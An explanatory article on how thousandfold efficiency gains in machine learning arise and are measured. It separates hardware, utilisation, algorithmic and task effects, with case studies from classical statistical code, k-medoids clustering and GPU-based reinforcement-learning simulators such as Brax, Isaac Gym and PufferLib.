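# Thousandfold efficiency gains in machine learning and how far computing is from its best use

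## What an efficiency gain is and how it is measured

Machine learning is a way of building programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing the rules by hand. An efficiency gain in machine learning is a reduction in the time, computation, electricity or money needed to get a result. Most gains are between twofold and tenfold. In a few areas, including classical statistical software, the training of simulated robots and weather forecasting, researchers have cut the resources needed for a job by a factor of about a thousand, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

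Thousandfold efficiency gains on some tasks raise the question of how wasteful the rest of computing is. A large gain is evidence of waste only if the old program did the same job as the new one on comparable hardware. If most of the gain came from a newer chip, or if the new program does a slightly easier job, the old program may have been about as efficient as was possible at the time. To use a speedup as evidence of waste, we therefore need to separate the effects of the program, the hardware and the task, and we need terms for each.

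### Training, running and the work of a chip

A machine-learning model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and both training and running it cost money. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly measuring the model's error on examples and adjusting the numbers to reduce it. Running the model, called inference, applies the trained parameters to new inputs. Training is a one-off expense, while running costs recur with every use. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) cites 2019 estimates by NVIDIA and Amazon that running models made up 80–90% of machine-learning work.

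Developers can use less compute to train a model and more to run it, or the reverse. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that writes 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and uses a second model to pick the best. On one test this helped at least as much as 26 times more training would have. The extra training took about 0.05% of the compute of the original run, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before. Training and running efficiency are easy to confuse. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published estimates of how quickly language models become more efficient, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two of the estimates concern training and the third concerns running, so their agreement is not the independent confirmation it appears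 to be.

The usual unit of computational work, or compute, is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. A common estimate for training a language model, which predicts text piece by piece, is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of training text. Patel and Han use this estimate in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each piece of text, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion pieces of text takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

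How long that takes depends on the chip's peak speed, in FLOP per second, and its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can move each second between memory and the arithmetic units. *Roofline Analysis*, yashjayswal24's notes on JAX's *How to Scale Your Model*, gives Google's TPU v5e a peak of 197 trillion FLOP per second and a bandwidth of 820 billion bytes per second, so a program must do about 240 operations on every byte it fetches to reach peak speed. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* states the general rule that the attainable speed is either the peak speed or the bandwidth multiplied by the operations per byte, whichever is lower.

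The consequences can be drastic. Suppose the chip generates text for one user, and each parameter takes up two bytes. Every parameter fetched supports one multiplication and one addition, so the program does one operation per byte and cannot exceed 820 billion FLOP per second, or 0.4% of the peak. If it serves 240 users in one batch, each fetch supports 240 times as much arithmetic, and the chip can in principle run at full speed. The model and the number of operations per answer stay the same. (The sum leaves out the memory that each conversation takes up, which in practice limits the batch.)

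Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. *The Framework Tax* (2023) defines it as the ratio of observed to theoretical FLOP per second. Better chips do not automatically raise it. According to course notes from the University of Washington, each generation of chips adds a lot of arithmetic capacity, while memory bandwidth is harder to increase. A program limited by memory bandwidth will therefore gain less from a new chip than the chip's advertised speed suggests.

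### Why one change has several multipliers

Because of these limits, run time often doesn't track FLOP count. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, timed layers of image-recognition networks that slide a small filter across a picture. They varied the sizes of the picture and filter and the number of channels while holding the FLOP count constant, and ran each configuration 2,000 times on an Nvidia RTX 4090. Layers with equal counts took different times because a chip can spread work across the picture more easily than work inside the filter. An earlier team had found the same on a laptop chip and proposed a formula to correct for it. On the RTX 4090, run times showed jumps and oscillations that the formula generally underestimated.

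Sparse networks, in which most parameters are zero or inactive for a given input, can cut the theoretical FLOP count by several orders of magnitude, but Dehghani and colleagues note that the speedups are much smaller, partly because memory access is so much slower than arithmetic. Conversely, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that FlashAttention, a rewritten routine for a central step in language models, reduces time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

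Energy use follows neither measure closely. A chip draws some power even when its arithmetic units are idle. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models in 1,858 configurations on two Nvidia data-centre chips, the H100 and the newer B200. Larger batches could cut the energy per piece of text by a factor of 3 to 5, but each user waited longer. Spreading a batch of the same size over more B200s shortened the wait in 81% of cases and raised the energy used in every case. For models that analyse program code, *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) reports no correlation between FLOP and energy on one task and a positive correlation on another.

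An efficiency gain measured in money also includes changes in the price of hardware. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared two measures of progress in training an image classifier to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015. The FLOP count had fallen 10x, while the cost in a public contest had fallen 184x, from $2,323 to $12.60, because cost also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud rental and higher utilisation. The two figures cover different years, so their ratio is only a rough guide to how much those other causes contributed.

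Training data is another resource that has to be measured separately. GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, matched the 2012 network AlexNet after one-eleventh as many passes through the training pictures, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, so the total FLOP fell by a factor of 4.3.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A fair comparison of methods holds the result fixed. Davidson and colleagues do this with the compute-equivalent gain, which is the training compute the old method needs to match the new one, divided by the compute the new one used. If the old method needs five times as much, the gain is 5. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a similar measure for running costs, which is the least spending needed for a system to reach a fixed score.

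A single number is enough only if the gain is the same at every size of training run. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define it as a function. If the old method uses compute C, and the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C), the gain at that scale is f(C). Suppose that the error above some unavoidable minimum shrinks as A × C^(−a) under the old method and as B × C^(−b) under the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives

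f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b).

When a equals b, the gain is the same at every C. When b is larger, the gain grows with compute. With a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, for example, f(C) grows as C^0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about four. A method with a 5x gain in a small test would then have a 20x gain in a run with a thousand times the compute, even though the method is the same. If the old method levels off below the new one's performance, it can't match the new one with any amount of compute, and the gain has no finite value.

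The gain also depends heavily on the task used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human demonstrations and ratings, has a gain of more than 3,900x at following instructions, more than 130x on some other language tests, and none on many others.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. A run of 10^25 FLOP with a method four times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, warns that the idea breaks down for distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, a nominal gain of about thirtyfold. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which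 had to be trained first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy existing capabilities, but that is not equivalent to having thirty times the compute to build a more capable model.

### Where a speedup comes from

A claimed speedup can have six sources, and most large ones combine several.

1. Faster hardware. The new program may run on a newer chip, or on more chips. A new generation can bring less than its reputation: at matched response times, Chung and colleagues found that the B200 used a median of 35% less energy than the H100 on language models.
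2. Fuller use of the chip. Utilisation rises when a program works in larger batches, makes fewer trips to memory, or stops leaving the chip idle while the rest of the machine prepares data.
3. Fewer operations for the same result. A constant-factor speedup stays about the same as the problem grows, while a complexity speedup grows with it. Sorting is the textbook case. Simple methods take on the order of n² steps for n items and better ones about n log n, a ratio of roughly 100 for a thousand items and 50,000 for a million.
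4. Better data. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment crossed model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, better text accounted for a 12.0x gain and better designs for 3.7x. These were small models, which may profit more from careful selection than large ones do.
5. An easier or approximate task. A surrogate model, a neural network trained to reproduce the output of a slower simulation, is fast partly because it accepts some error. Claims that a method is almost as good and far cheaper belong here too. Dehghani and colleagues call such comparisons invalid, because the older method, retuned for low cost, might do just as well.
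6. A weak baseline. The baseline is the older method, program and hardware that the speedup is measured against. If nobody had tuned it, part of the gain was available all along.

An invented case shows how ordinary factors reach a thousand. A team used to need 1,000 hours to train a network that labels satellite photographs, and now needs one. A chip with ten times the speed brings the job down to 100 hours. Rewriting the program lifts utilisation from 8% to 40%, a factor of 5, which leaves 20 hours. A new network design needs a quarter of the operations per photograph at the same accuracy, which leaves 5. Finally the team settles for 90% accuracy where it used to demand 94%, and stops after a fifth of the training. The product is 10 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 1,000. If the new chip also draws twice the power and rents for four times the price per hour, the same change has six different multipliers:

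| Measure | Gain |
|---|---|
| Time | 1,000x |
| Energy | 500x |
| Money | 250x |
| FLOP | 20x |
| Photographs processed in training | 5x |
| Compute-equivalent gain at 94% accuracy | 4x |

Only the factor of 4 from the new design is algorithmic in the strict sense, meaning fewer operations for the same result. A looser usage also counts the rewritten program, for 20x in all, and this 20x measures the waste in the old software. The tenfold gain from the chip doesn't measure how well the team used the old one, and the last factor of 5 would be lost if the target returned to 94%. Even the 20x depends on the baseline. If competent teams were already reaching 40% utilisation on the old chip, the rewrite corrected one team's carelessness and is poor evidence about computing in general.

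The factors in this example multiply exactly because each was measured with the earlier changes already in place. Gains measured separately don't necessarily multiply this way. When Gundlach and colleagues tested a series of improvements to small language models one at a time, the product of the gains was 21.7x, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9x.

The best-known early measurement of this kind dealt with most of the six sources by design. Hernandez and Brown asked how much compute it took, year by year, to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Between 2012 and 2019 the compute needed fell 44x, halving every 16 months, while the historical rate of improvement in chips would have given 11x. They counted operations, so neither faster hardware nor higher utilisation could affect the figure, and they kept the photographs and the target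 accuracy fixed. EfficientNet, the most efficient network at the end of the period, needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. The baseline remained a weak point. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and the gain would have been 30x if its training had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also multiplied the 25x gain up to 2018 by a 300,000x growth in the compute of the largest training runs to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, a step they called more speculative than the rest. Researchers have since moved to language models, for which one estimate of the gain between 2012 and 2023 is 22,000x.

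## Replacing wasteful code in classical machine learning

The simplest thousandfold gains come from removing work that doesn't affect the answer. They are easiest to find in classical machine learning (the statistical methods that came before deep neural networks, such as clustering and logistic regression) because the programs are short enough to follow line by line. In his blog post *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, AI researcher John Wentworth collects several examples to explain why Hernandez and Brown's 44x gain in image recognition did not surprise him.

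### A loop in the wrong order

Wentworth's largest example concerns scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine-learning library. He says it once included a translation routine that counted how often each French word occurred alongside each English word in pairs of matching sentences. If French sentences containing "cochon" usually have English translations containing "pig", the two words probably mean the same thing.

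For every combination of a French word and an English word in the vocabulary, the slow version read through all the sentence pairs and counted those that contained both words. The fast version read the sentence pairs only once. In each pair, it matched every French word with every English word and added one to the count for each combination. The counts are the same, provided that the fast version counts a word repeated within a sentence only once.

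Wentworth assumes 30,000 words in each language and 100,000 sentence pairs, with about 10 words in each sentence:

- Slow version: 30,000 × 30,000 × 100,000 = 90 trillion checks.
- Fast version: 100,000 × 10 × 10 = 10 million additions.

The slow version takes 9 million times as many steps as the fast one. The number of sentences cancels out, leaving (30,000/10)², so the gain depends on the ratio of vocabulary size to sentence length. At a billion steps per second, the slow version would take 25 hours and the fast one a hundredth of a second. Wentworth recalls that the old code would not have finished before a class assignment was due, and that the new code ran in under a second.

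The fast version exploits sparsity. Most French words never occur alongside most English words, so nearly all the possible entries are zero. A full table of counts would have 900 million cells, and setting them to zero would take 90 times as many steps as the counting itself. To get the whole speedup, the program must store only the word pairs that occur.

### The same arithmetic, thousands of times faster

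A program can also waste most of its time without doing any unnecessary arithmetic. Wentworth multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices (tables of numbers), which takes about two billion operations by the textbook method. Three nested loops in plain Python took 130 to 140 seconds. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, took about 40 milliseconds, making it more than 3,000 times faster.

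Wentworth did not measure how much each cause contributed, but an MIT lecture does so for a larger matrix product. Chen (2025), in *Software Performance Engineering*, gives timings for multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on one 18-core machine, which takes 137 billion operations.

| Version | Seconds | Gain from this step | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 21,042 | – | 0.00075% |
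| Same loops in C | 1,156 | 18x | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5x | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 3.3x | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18x | 5.4% |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3x | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9x | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions by hand, other tuning | 0.39 | 1.8x | 41.7% |

The first gain comes from compiled code. Python interprets each statement every time it runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand.

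Reordering the loops and dividing the matrices make better use of the cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor. The processor fetches data from main memory in blocks of 64 bytes, enough for eight numbers, and keeps recent blocks in the cache. The numbers in a row lie next to each other in memory, so a program that moves along a row uses all eight. A program that moves down a column uses one number from each block, and the block may have left the cache before the program needs the other seven. The original loops moved down the columns of one matrix. In the better order, the innermost loop moves only along rows, which cut the share of accesses that missed the largest cache from 7.7% to 1.0%. Dividing the matrices lets the program reuse a small piece many times while it is still in the cache.

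Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. A program that handles its numbers singly leaves most of the arithmetic hardware idle.

The total gain is 53,292x. Without the contribution of the 18 cores, it is about 3,000x, close to Wentworth's figure, although his NumPy may have used several cores too. But hardly anyone who needed a fast matrix product was using the slow version. Intel's ready-made library took 0.41 seconds, so the hand-tuned program only matched software that people could already call in one line. Chen also warns students that matrix multiplication is an exception, and that other programs have less room for improvement and better baselines.

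Two of Wentworth's other rewrites gave speedups closer to a hundredfold. As a student he simulated a biochemical oscillator in Python, and his professor suggested booking a supercomputer. He instead spent three days rewriting the program in C, and then an hour of running it on his laptop gave him enough data. At a company, he rewrote a recommendation routine and cut its running time from about a second to under 10 milliseconds.

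### When the gain grows with the problem

Rewriting a matrix product in C speeds it up by a constant factor. The old and new programs do the same number of operations, so doubling the matrices' dimensions makes both take roughly eight times as long. In contrast, the speedup from reordering the steps in the word counter grows with the vocabulary.

Wentworth's clearest complexity speedup was for an algorithm Facebook published that uses the network of a person's mutual friends to estimate how close they are to each friend. The published version took on the order of n⁴ steps for a person with n friends, and he found a way to do it in about n² steps. Ignoring constant factors, the speedup is n², which is 2,500x for a person with 50 friends and 250,000x for a person with 500.

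Sparsity can also produce complexity speedups. Inverting an n × n matrix ordinarily takes about n³ steps, but if nearly all its entries are zero, a program that skips them may need only about n. Sparsity can be hard to spot. In some of Wentworth's problems the matrix had few zeros, but he could write it as a sparse matrix plus a simple correction and solve an equivalent sparse problem. The method could then handle his company's entire database instead of about a thousand items. A more ordinary speedup comes from database indexes, which let a program go straight to the right record instead of reading every one. Wentworth reports that gains in the thousands are common.

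Wentworth generalizes from these cases that complexity speedups usually exceed 1000x, unless they pay off only on impossibly large problems. He adds that deep learning had seen no complexity breakthrough in roughly the ten years before he wrote, so a 44x gain from lesser improvements was normal.

The claim is too strong for problems of moderate size. Better sorting methods gain only about 100x on a thousand items. Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices replaces eight multiplications of half-size blocks with seven. Each halving saves a factor of 8/7, so even ten halvings give less than 4x. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* reports gains over NumPy of 8x to 30x on large matrices of whole numbers, which is useful but far below 1000x, and no gain on matrices of fractional numbers. The difference suggests that part of the gain came from a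 slow whole-number routine in NumPy.

Some matrix methods do fit Wentworth's useless category. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, know of no working implementation of the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 or its successors. These need fewer steps than Strassen's method on large enough matrices, but their constant factors are enormous. (No method can need fewer than about n² steps, since it has to read every entry.)

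In a much broader test, Sherry and Thompson also traced improvements in the complexity of 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks, using more than 1,100 research papers. Each family is a set of exact methods for the same problem. Just under half the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved enormously, typically because the first method took exponentially many steps and a later one did not. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most like a given one, the gain was 15-fold for a hundred items and about 4-million-fold for a hundred million items.

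The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems of size one thousand, 15% for one million and 28% for one billion. Over 50 years, those rates compound to about 18x, 1,100x and 230,000x. A thousandfold gain is therefore typical for large problems over several decades but uncommon for small ones. These figures ignore constant factors, which could have grown enough to cancel the gains. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the step counts for 65% of the families and found almost no growth in these factors.

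The remark about deep learning has held up less well, because later estimates of deep learning's progress are much larger, such as the 22,000x for language models. A method whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run also resembles a complexity speedup, even if nobody has proved a formula for how many steps it takes.

### A documented thousandfold gain

Apart from the NumPy timing, Wentworth's examples are recollections. He gives no version numbers or original code that would let others repeat the tests, and he says these stories shouldn't give readers much confidence in his view. The slow versions often didn't use the best known methods. Database indexes and methods for sparse matrices were standard long before he used them. His examples are good evidence that popular software can be far less efficient than known methods, but weaker evidence that the best known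 methods are wasteful.

Clustering, which groups similar objects, provides a stronger case. One classical approach represents each of k groups by its most central member, called a medoid, and tries to minimise the total distance between the objects and their nearest medoids. The standard method, Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM, 1987), starts with k medoids and repeatedly searches for the best swap between a medoid and another object. With n objects there are k(n − k) possible swaps, and evaluating each one takes a pass through the data, so every round takes about k(n − k)² steps.

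Schubert and Rousseeuw (2020), in *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering*, found that most of these steps repeat the same calculation. When the program considers a candidate medoid, any object closer to the candidate than to its current medoid will move to the candidate, whichever medoid the program removes. Among the remaining objects, a removal affects only those in the removed medoid's group, or about one object in k. The program can therefore keep one shared total for the changes that don't depend on the removal, and a separate total for each of the k medoids for those that do. A single pass then evaluates all k swaps for that candidate, which eliminates the factor of k and gives exactly the same result as PAM.

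On measurements of 1,600 plant leaves, this made the swapping phase about 0.75 × k times faster. Schubert and Rousseeuw made it another 2 to 7 times faster by making each useful swap immediately instead of searching for the best one. The second change can lead to a different grouping, but the quality was comparable. With k = 200, the two changes together made the swapping phase 1,191 times faster.

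With k = 100, swapping was 458 times faster, but the full clustering was only about 160 times faster, falling from 53.8 seconds to 0.34, not counting a tenth of a second to compute the distances. Swapping immediately had been in print as an idea since 1983, and adding it alone to PAM brought the time down to 7 seconds. The new program was about 21 times faster than that version. Even so, a method that people had used and studied for three decades still contained a removable factor of k.

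### How typical such gains are

AlgoTune, a test of AI systems, gives some idea of how much faster ordinary library code could be. *AlgoTune (2025)* introduced it with 120 tasks, and Epoch AI describes a version with 154. In each task, a language model must write a program that produces correct output faster than a reference from a popular library such as scikit-learn or SciPy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has a score of 2.05x on AlgoTune's website. Stronger models have since appeared, and an overall score can hide a few very large gains, but a typical library routine does not seem to be a thousand times slower than a capable programmer could make it.

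Slow classical code can also exaggerate the benefits of whatever replaces it. In topology optimisation, engineers compute the best shape for a part under load, and several teams have trained neural networks to do this faster. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization (2026)* reran released code for these methods. In four comparisons, replacing only the classical program's equation solver with a more efficient one reduced the networks' advantage by a factor of 4.2 to 20.

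Measuring how fast algorithms usually improve requires looking at whole fields, not only at their successes. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) surveyed logical satisfiability, chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research, and machine learning. Better algorithms had generally contributed between 50% and about 100% as much progress as hardware, and progress tended to be incremental and fairly smooth. In chess and Go, hardware accounted for about half of the progress up to that time. The fastest steady improvement was in mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. Some of its solvers had roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, a pace that gives 1000x in ten years.

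Grace warns that people tend to report on the problems where progress has been fastest, and satisfiability shows how large this effect can be. The task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or to establish that none exist. One researcher chose a list of formulas to illustrate progress. The time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a gain of 16,000x on unspecified hardware, while another remained unsolved. Grace also analysed 189 problems from consecutive public competitions between 2007 and 2011, which the organisers had not picked to show progress. The best solving time fell by an average of 35% in two years. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take about 32 years.

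## Reinforcement learning with the simulator on the graphics chip

The clustering and matrix rewrites made better use of the processor the old programs already ran on. In reinforcement learning, researchers have reported gains of 1,000x or more from moving the simulator, which is half of the program, to the graphics chip.

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network, called the agent, receives a description of its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Each such round is called a step. The training program adjusts the network's parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Agents usually practise in a simulated world, called an environment, such as a video game or a physics model of a robot. Learning even a simple skill such as walking can take millions to billions of these steps, according to *Speeding Up Reinforcement Learning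 with a New Physics Simulation Engine* (Freeman and Frey, 2021).

### Why the usual arrangement is slow

Usually the simulator runs on the computer's main processor (CPU) and the network runs on a graphics chip (GPU), which does thousands of simple calculations at once. At every step, the program copies observations and rewards to the graphics chip, the network picks actions, and the program copies the actions back. Each chip spends much of its time waiting for the other.

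Moving only the physics to the graphics chip does not solve this. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier NVIDIA system that did so but still had to copy the state of the world to the processor to work out the rewards, then copy the results back for the neural network. Spreading the simulation over many machines adds more delays. Freeman and Frey estimate that fetching a step over a data centre's network takes more than 10,000 nanoseconds, compared with less than one if the data is already on the chip. Packing and unpacking the data also takes more computation than the simulation and learning.

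*PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) reports that training with standard libraries runs at hundreds to thousands of steps per second, with the graphics chip at 5–20% utilisation. (Utilisation here probably means the share of time the chip is busy, which gives a higher figure than the share of peak speed it reaches.) *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026) puts the simulator's share of training time at 50–90%. A faster simulator therefore can't produce a thousandfold gain alone. If simulation takes 90% of the time and becomes instantaneous, training is only 10 times faster. For larger gains, the learning and the copying have to speed up too.

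### Moving the world onto the chip

The remedy is to run the entire loop on the graphics chip. The programmer first rewrites the world as operations on arrays of numbers. JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs for such chips, needs a function that takes the old state of the world and returns a new one. *Jaxnasium* (2026) explains that ordinary environments don't work with JAX because they store the world as objects and modify them as the game proceeds. The arrays also need a fixed size, so a hand of up to ten cards becomes ten slots, with a special number marking the empty ones.

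Choices are harder to convert, because the chip is fastest when every copy of the world does the same operation at once. In Pong, the ball's vertical speed reverses if it hits a wall. An ordinary program checks for a hit and reverses the speed only when necessary. The array version calculates both speeds in every copy and keeps the correct one. This wastes some work, so Freeman and Frey prefer to replace the choice with a smooth formula, such as a contact force that depends on the distance between ball and wall. The waste can be large. Karten and colleagues' version of Pokémon Showdown, a battle simulator, calculates all 1,370 possible moves at every step, whichever one the player chose.

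JAX can then turn the function for one world into a function for thousands of worlds, with no further rewriting. Finally, the programmer compiles the whole loop, including the learning, as a single program, so that Python no longer starts each step. On CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, Karten and colleagues found that compiling many steps together was 3.2 times as fast as calling a compiled step repeatedly.

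Most of the gain comes from running many copies of the simulated world at once. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) found that a single world in JAX was sometimes slower than the ordinary Python version, but that running 2,000 copies on a graphics chip gave by far the lowest time per world. For the Pokémon simulator, compilation and the first thousand copies together gave a 560x gain, and going from 1,000 to 65,000 copies gave another 42x.

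### What PureJaxRL's 4,000x consists of

The best-known figure for this approach comes from PureJaxRL, a JAX library. Its co-developer Chris Lu announced "over 4000x training speedups" in a post quoted in *jax vectorized gridworld*. According to PureJaxRL's documentation, a single agent trains about 10 times faster than with CleanRL, a popular set of programs written in PyTorch, the most common library for neural networks. When PureJaxRL trains 2,048 agents at once, they all finish in half the time that one PyTorch agent takes, so it trains about 4,000 (2,048 × 2) times as many agents in the same time.

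If the two comparisons used similar tasks and baselines, the 4,000x is roughly 10 × 400. Training one agent takes a tenth of the time PyTorch needs to train one, and training 2,048 agents takes half of that PyTorch time, so 2,048 agents take only five times as long as one. Someone who needs one trained agent gets the 10x, while the other 400x is extra throughput that helps only people with hundreds or thousands of agents to train.

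Results in reinforcement learning depend heavily on the training program's settings, and Suarez notes that comparing methods accurately often takes hundreds or thousands of runs. The 4,000x gain assumes that the PyTorch user trains agents one after another. With a graphics chip that is mostly idle, a lab could train several at once, which would shrink the gain.

*JaxMARL* (2023), a library for training several agents that share a world, shows the same pattern. On one task, a single run takes 130 seconds, compared with over an hour in the older library PyMARL, a speedup of about 28x or slightly more. The headline speedup of 12,500x is for many runs trained in parallel.

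### Isaac Gym and Brax

Makoviychuk and colleagues compared Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's simulator for robots, with a serious effort by OpenAI. OpenAI had trained a simulated robot hand to turn a cube to requested positions, using 6,144 processor cores and eight of NVIDIA's V100 graphics chips. Training in Isaac Gym reached similar performance on one A100, the next generation of chip.

| Network | OpenAI's cluster | Isaac Gym, one A100 | Gain in time |
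|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory (20 successes in a row) | 30 hours | about 1 hour | 30x |
| With memory (37 successes in a row) | 17 hours | about 6 hours | 3x |

The paper's claim of a 100x to 1,000x gain over conventional training is much larger than either figure, but the saving in hardware was greater than the saving in time. OpenAI's 30-hour run used about 184,000 core-hours. If an A100 rents for the price of 100 processor cores, the cores alone cost about 1,800 times as much as the Isaac Gym run, or about 170 times as much as the Isaac Gym run for the network with memory. Part of the difference comes from the newer chip, and the two teams also used different physics software.

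Brax, the Google simulator that Freeman and Frey describe, gives a clearer thousandfold gain in time. A standard workstation, with the simulator on its processor and the network on its graphics chip, took about 3 hours to teach a four-legged figure called Ant to run well enough to reach a set score. Brax took about 10 seconds on an accelerator (a graphics chip or one of Google's own AI chips), which is roughly 1,000 times faster. Brax was already more than 10 times faster on a processor alone, because the simulator and the learning program no longer had to exchange data between separate processes. The accelerator, which runs thousands of simulated worlds in parallel, therefore adds a factor of at most about 100. Some of the gain may also come from tuning, since Freeman and Frey compared their optimised version of the learning method with a standard one.

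More recent comparisons suggest how much of the speedup comes from the chip itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Massively Parallel Simulation for Low-Thrust Multi-Revolution Rendezvous* (2026) timed a spacecraft simulation without the learning. One NVIDIA L40 graphics chip running 10,000 copies of the simulation was 67 times faster than the best result from 16 processor cores. *Assistax* (2025), a set of tasks for robots that help people, reports that a training run took 20 minutes, compared with 8.3 hours in an older simulator. The paper describes this 25x gain as indicative because the two systems also distribute the work differently.

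### Fast worlds on an ordinary processor

PufferLib achieves similar speeds with simulators that stay on the processor. Suarez, who developed it, argues that only certain worlds, such as those with heavy physics, are worth moving to the graphics chip. PufferLib 2.0 came with 12 games written in C, each running at more than a million steps per second on one processor core. The games write their observations straight into memory that the training program reads, which avoids several rounds of copying. While the network chooses actions for half of the worlds, the processor simulates the other half, so neither chip sits idle for long.

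Training, including the learning, ran at 300,000 to 1.2 million steps per second on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The real Atari games, which need an emulator, ran at only 30,000 steps per second, still 30 times faster than the original CleanRL. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* raised the top speed to 4 million steps per second on the newer RTX 5090. That speed requires networks of only about 150,000 parameters, and it falls to between 500,000 and 1 million with 2 to 3 million parameters.

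Other teams have found that a good program on the processor can match or beat one on the graphics chip. *UniLab* (2026) trained a robot in 109 minutes with the physics on the processor, compared with 111 to 121 minutes for a system that kept everything on the graphics chip. Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive 2.0* rebuilt a driving simulator that had run on the graphics chip, and training sped up from about 50,000 steps per second to 300,000. Memory layout and batching had slowed the old version. Much of the apparent benefit of a graphics chip therefore comes from removing copies and delays.

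Moving the simulator to the graphics chip speeds up training even for very simple worlds. Karten and colleagues converted PufferLib's Pong to JAX and ran both versions on a machine with an RTX 5090. The simulator alone became 4.6 times faster, while training became 42 times faster, rising from 854,000 to 35.5 million steps per second. Compiling the simulator and network together produced the training gain by ending the traffic between the CPU and the graphics chip. The simulator had not been limiting training, since the C version could already produce 60 million steps per second.

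PufferLib has since added an option to run worlds on the graphics chip, according to PufferAI's documentation for version 5.0. There, PufferAI says that an agent for Breakout trains in under a second on an RTX 5090, but doesn't give the agent's score. Version 3.0 needed 20 to 30 seconds to solve the game on the same card. PufferAI has also dropped support for environments written in Python because they were more than 100 times slower.

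### Where simulation speed stands

Speeds now differ greatly between simulated tasks. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, runs CartPole 230 times faster than a task of pushing a soft object on the same graphics card. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) simulates a humanoid robot doing household jobs, and one copy with three cameras runs at only a few hundred steps per second. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot-hand research, gives speeds for Isaac Gym and its successor, Isaac Lab.

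| World | Hardware | Steps per second | Includes learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (Karten and colleagues) | one RTX 5090 | 35.5 million | yes |
| Arcade games (PufferAI) | one RTX 5090 | 2–4 million | yes |
| CartPole (*CRESSim-Neo*) | one RTX 4090 | 2.03 million | no |
| Robot-hand task, Isaac Lab (*Learning Dexterous Manipulation*) | eight RTX Pro 6000 | over 900,000 | yes |
| Robot hand, Isaac Gym (*Learning Dexterous Manipulation*) | one A100 | 150,000 | no |
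| Pushing a soft object (*CRESSim-Neo*) | one RTX 4090 | 8,860 | no |
| Household humanoid, one copy with cameras (*BiGym 2.0*) | one processor core and an RTX 5090 | 210–278 | no |

The rows are not a ranking. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* warns that a speed means little without the number of copies, the chip, the length of a simulated step, the amount of computation used to solve the physics, and whether the figure includes rendering and learning.

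Extra copies also help less in complicated worlds. On one NVIDIA L4, *Alloy* (2026) found that going from one copy to 64 multiplied the speed by 39 for a robot arm but by only 13 for pouring water. CRESSim-Neo's soft-object task stops getting faster at around 512 copies. Using cameras in Brax would have brought back the copying at every step, because Brax originally drew its images on the processor, so *PixelBrax* (2025) moved the drawing to the graphics chip too.

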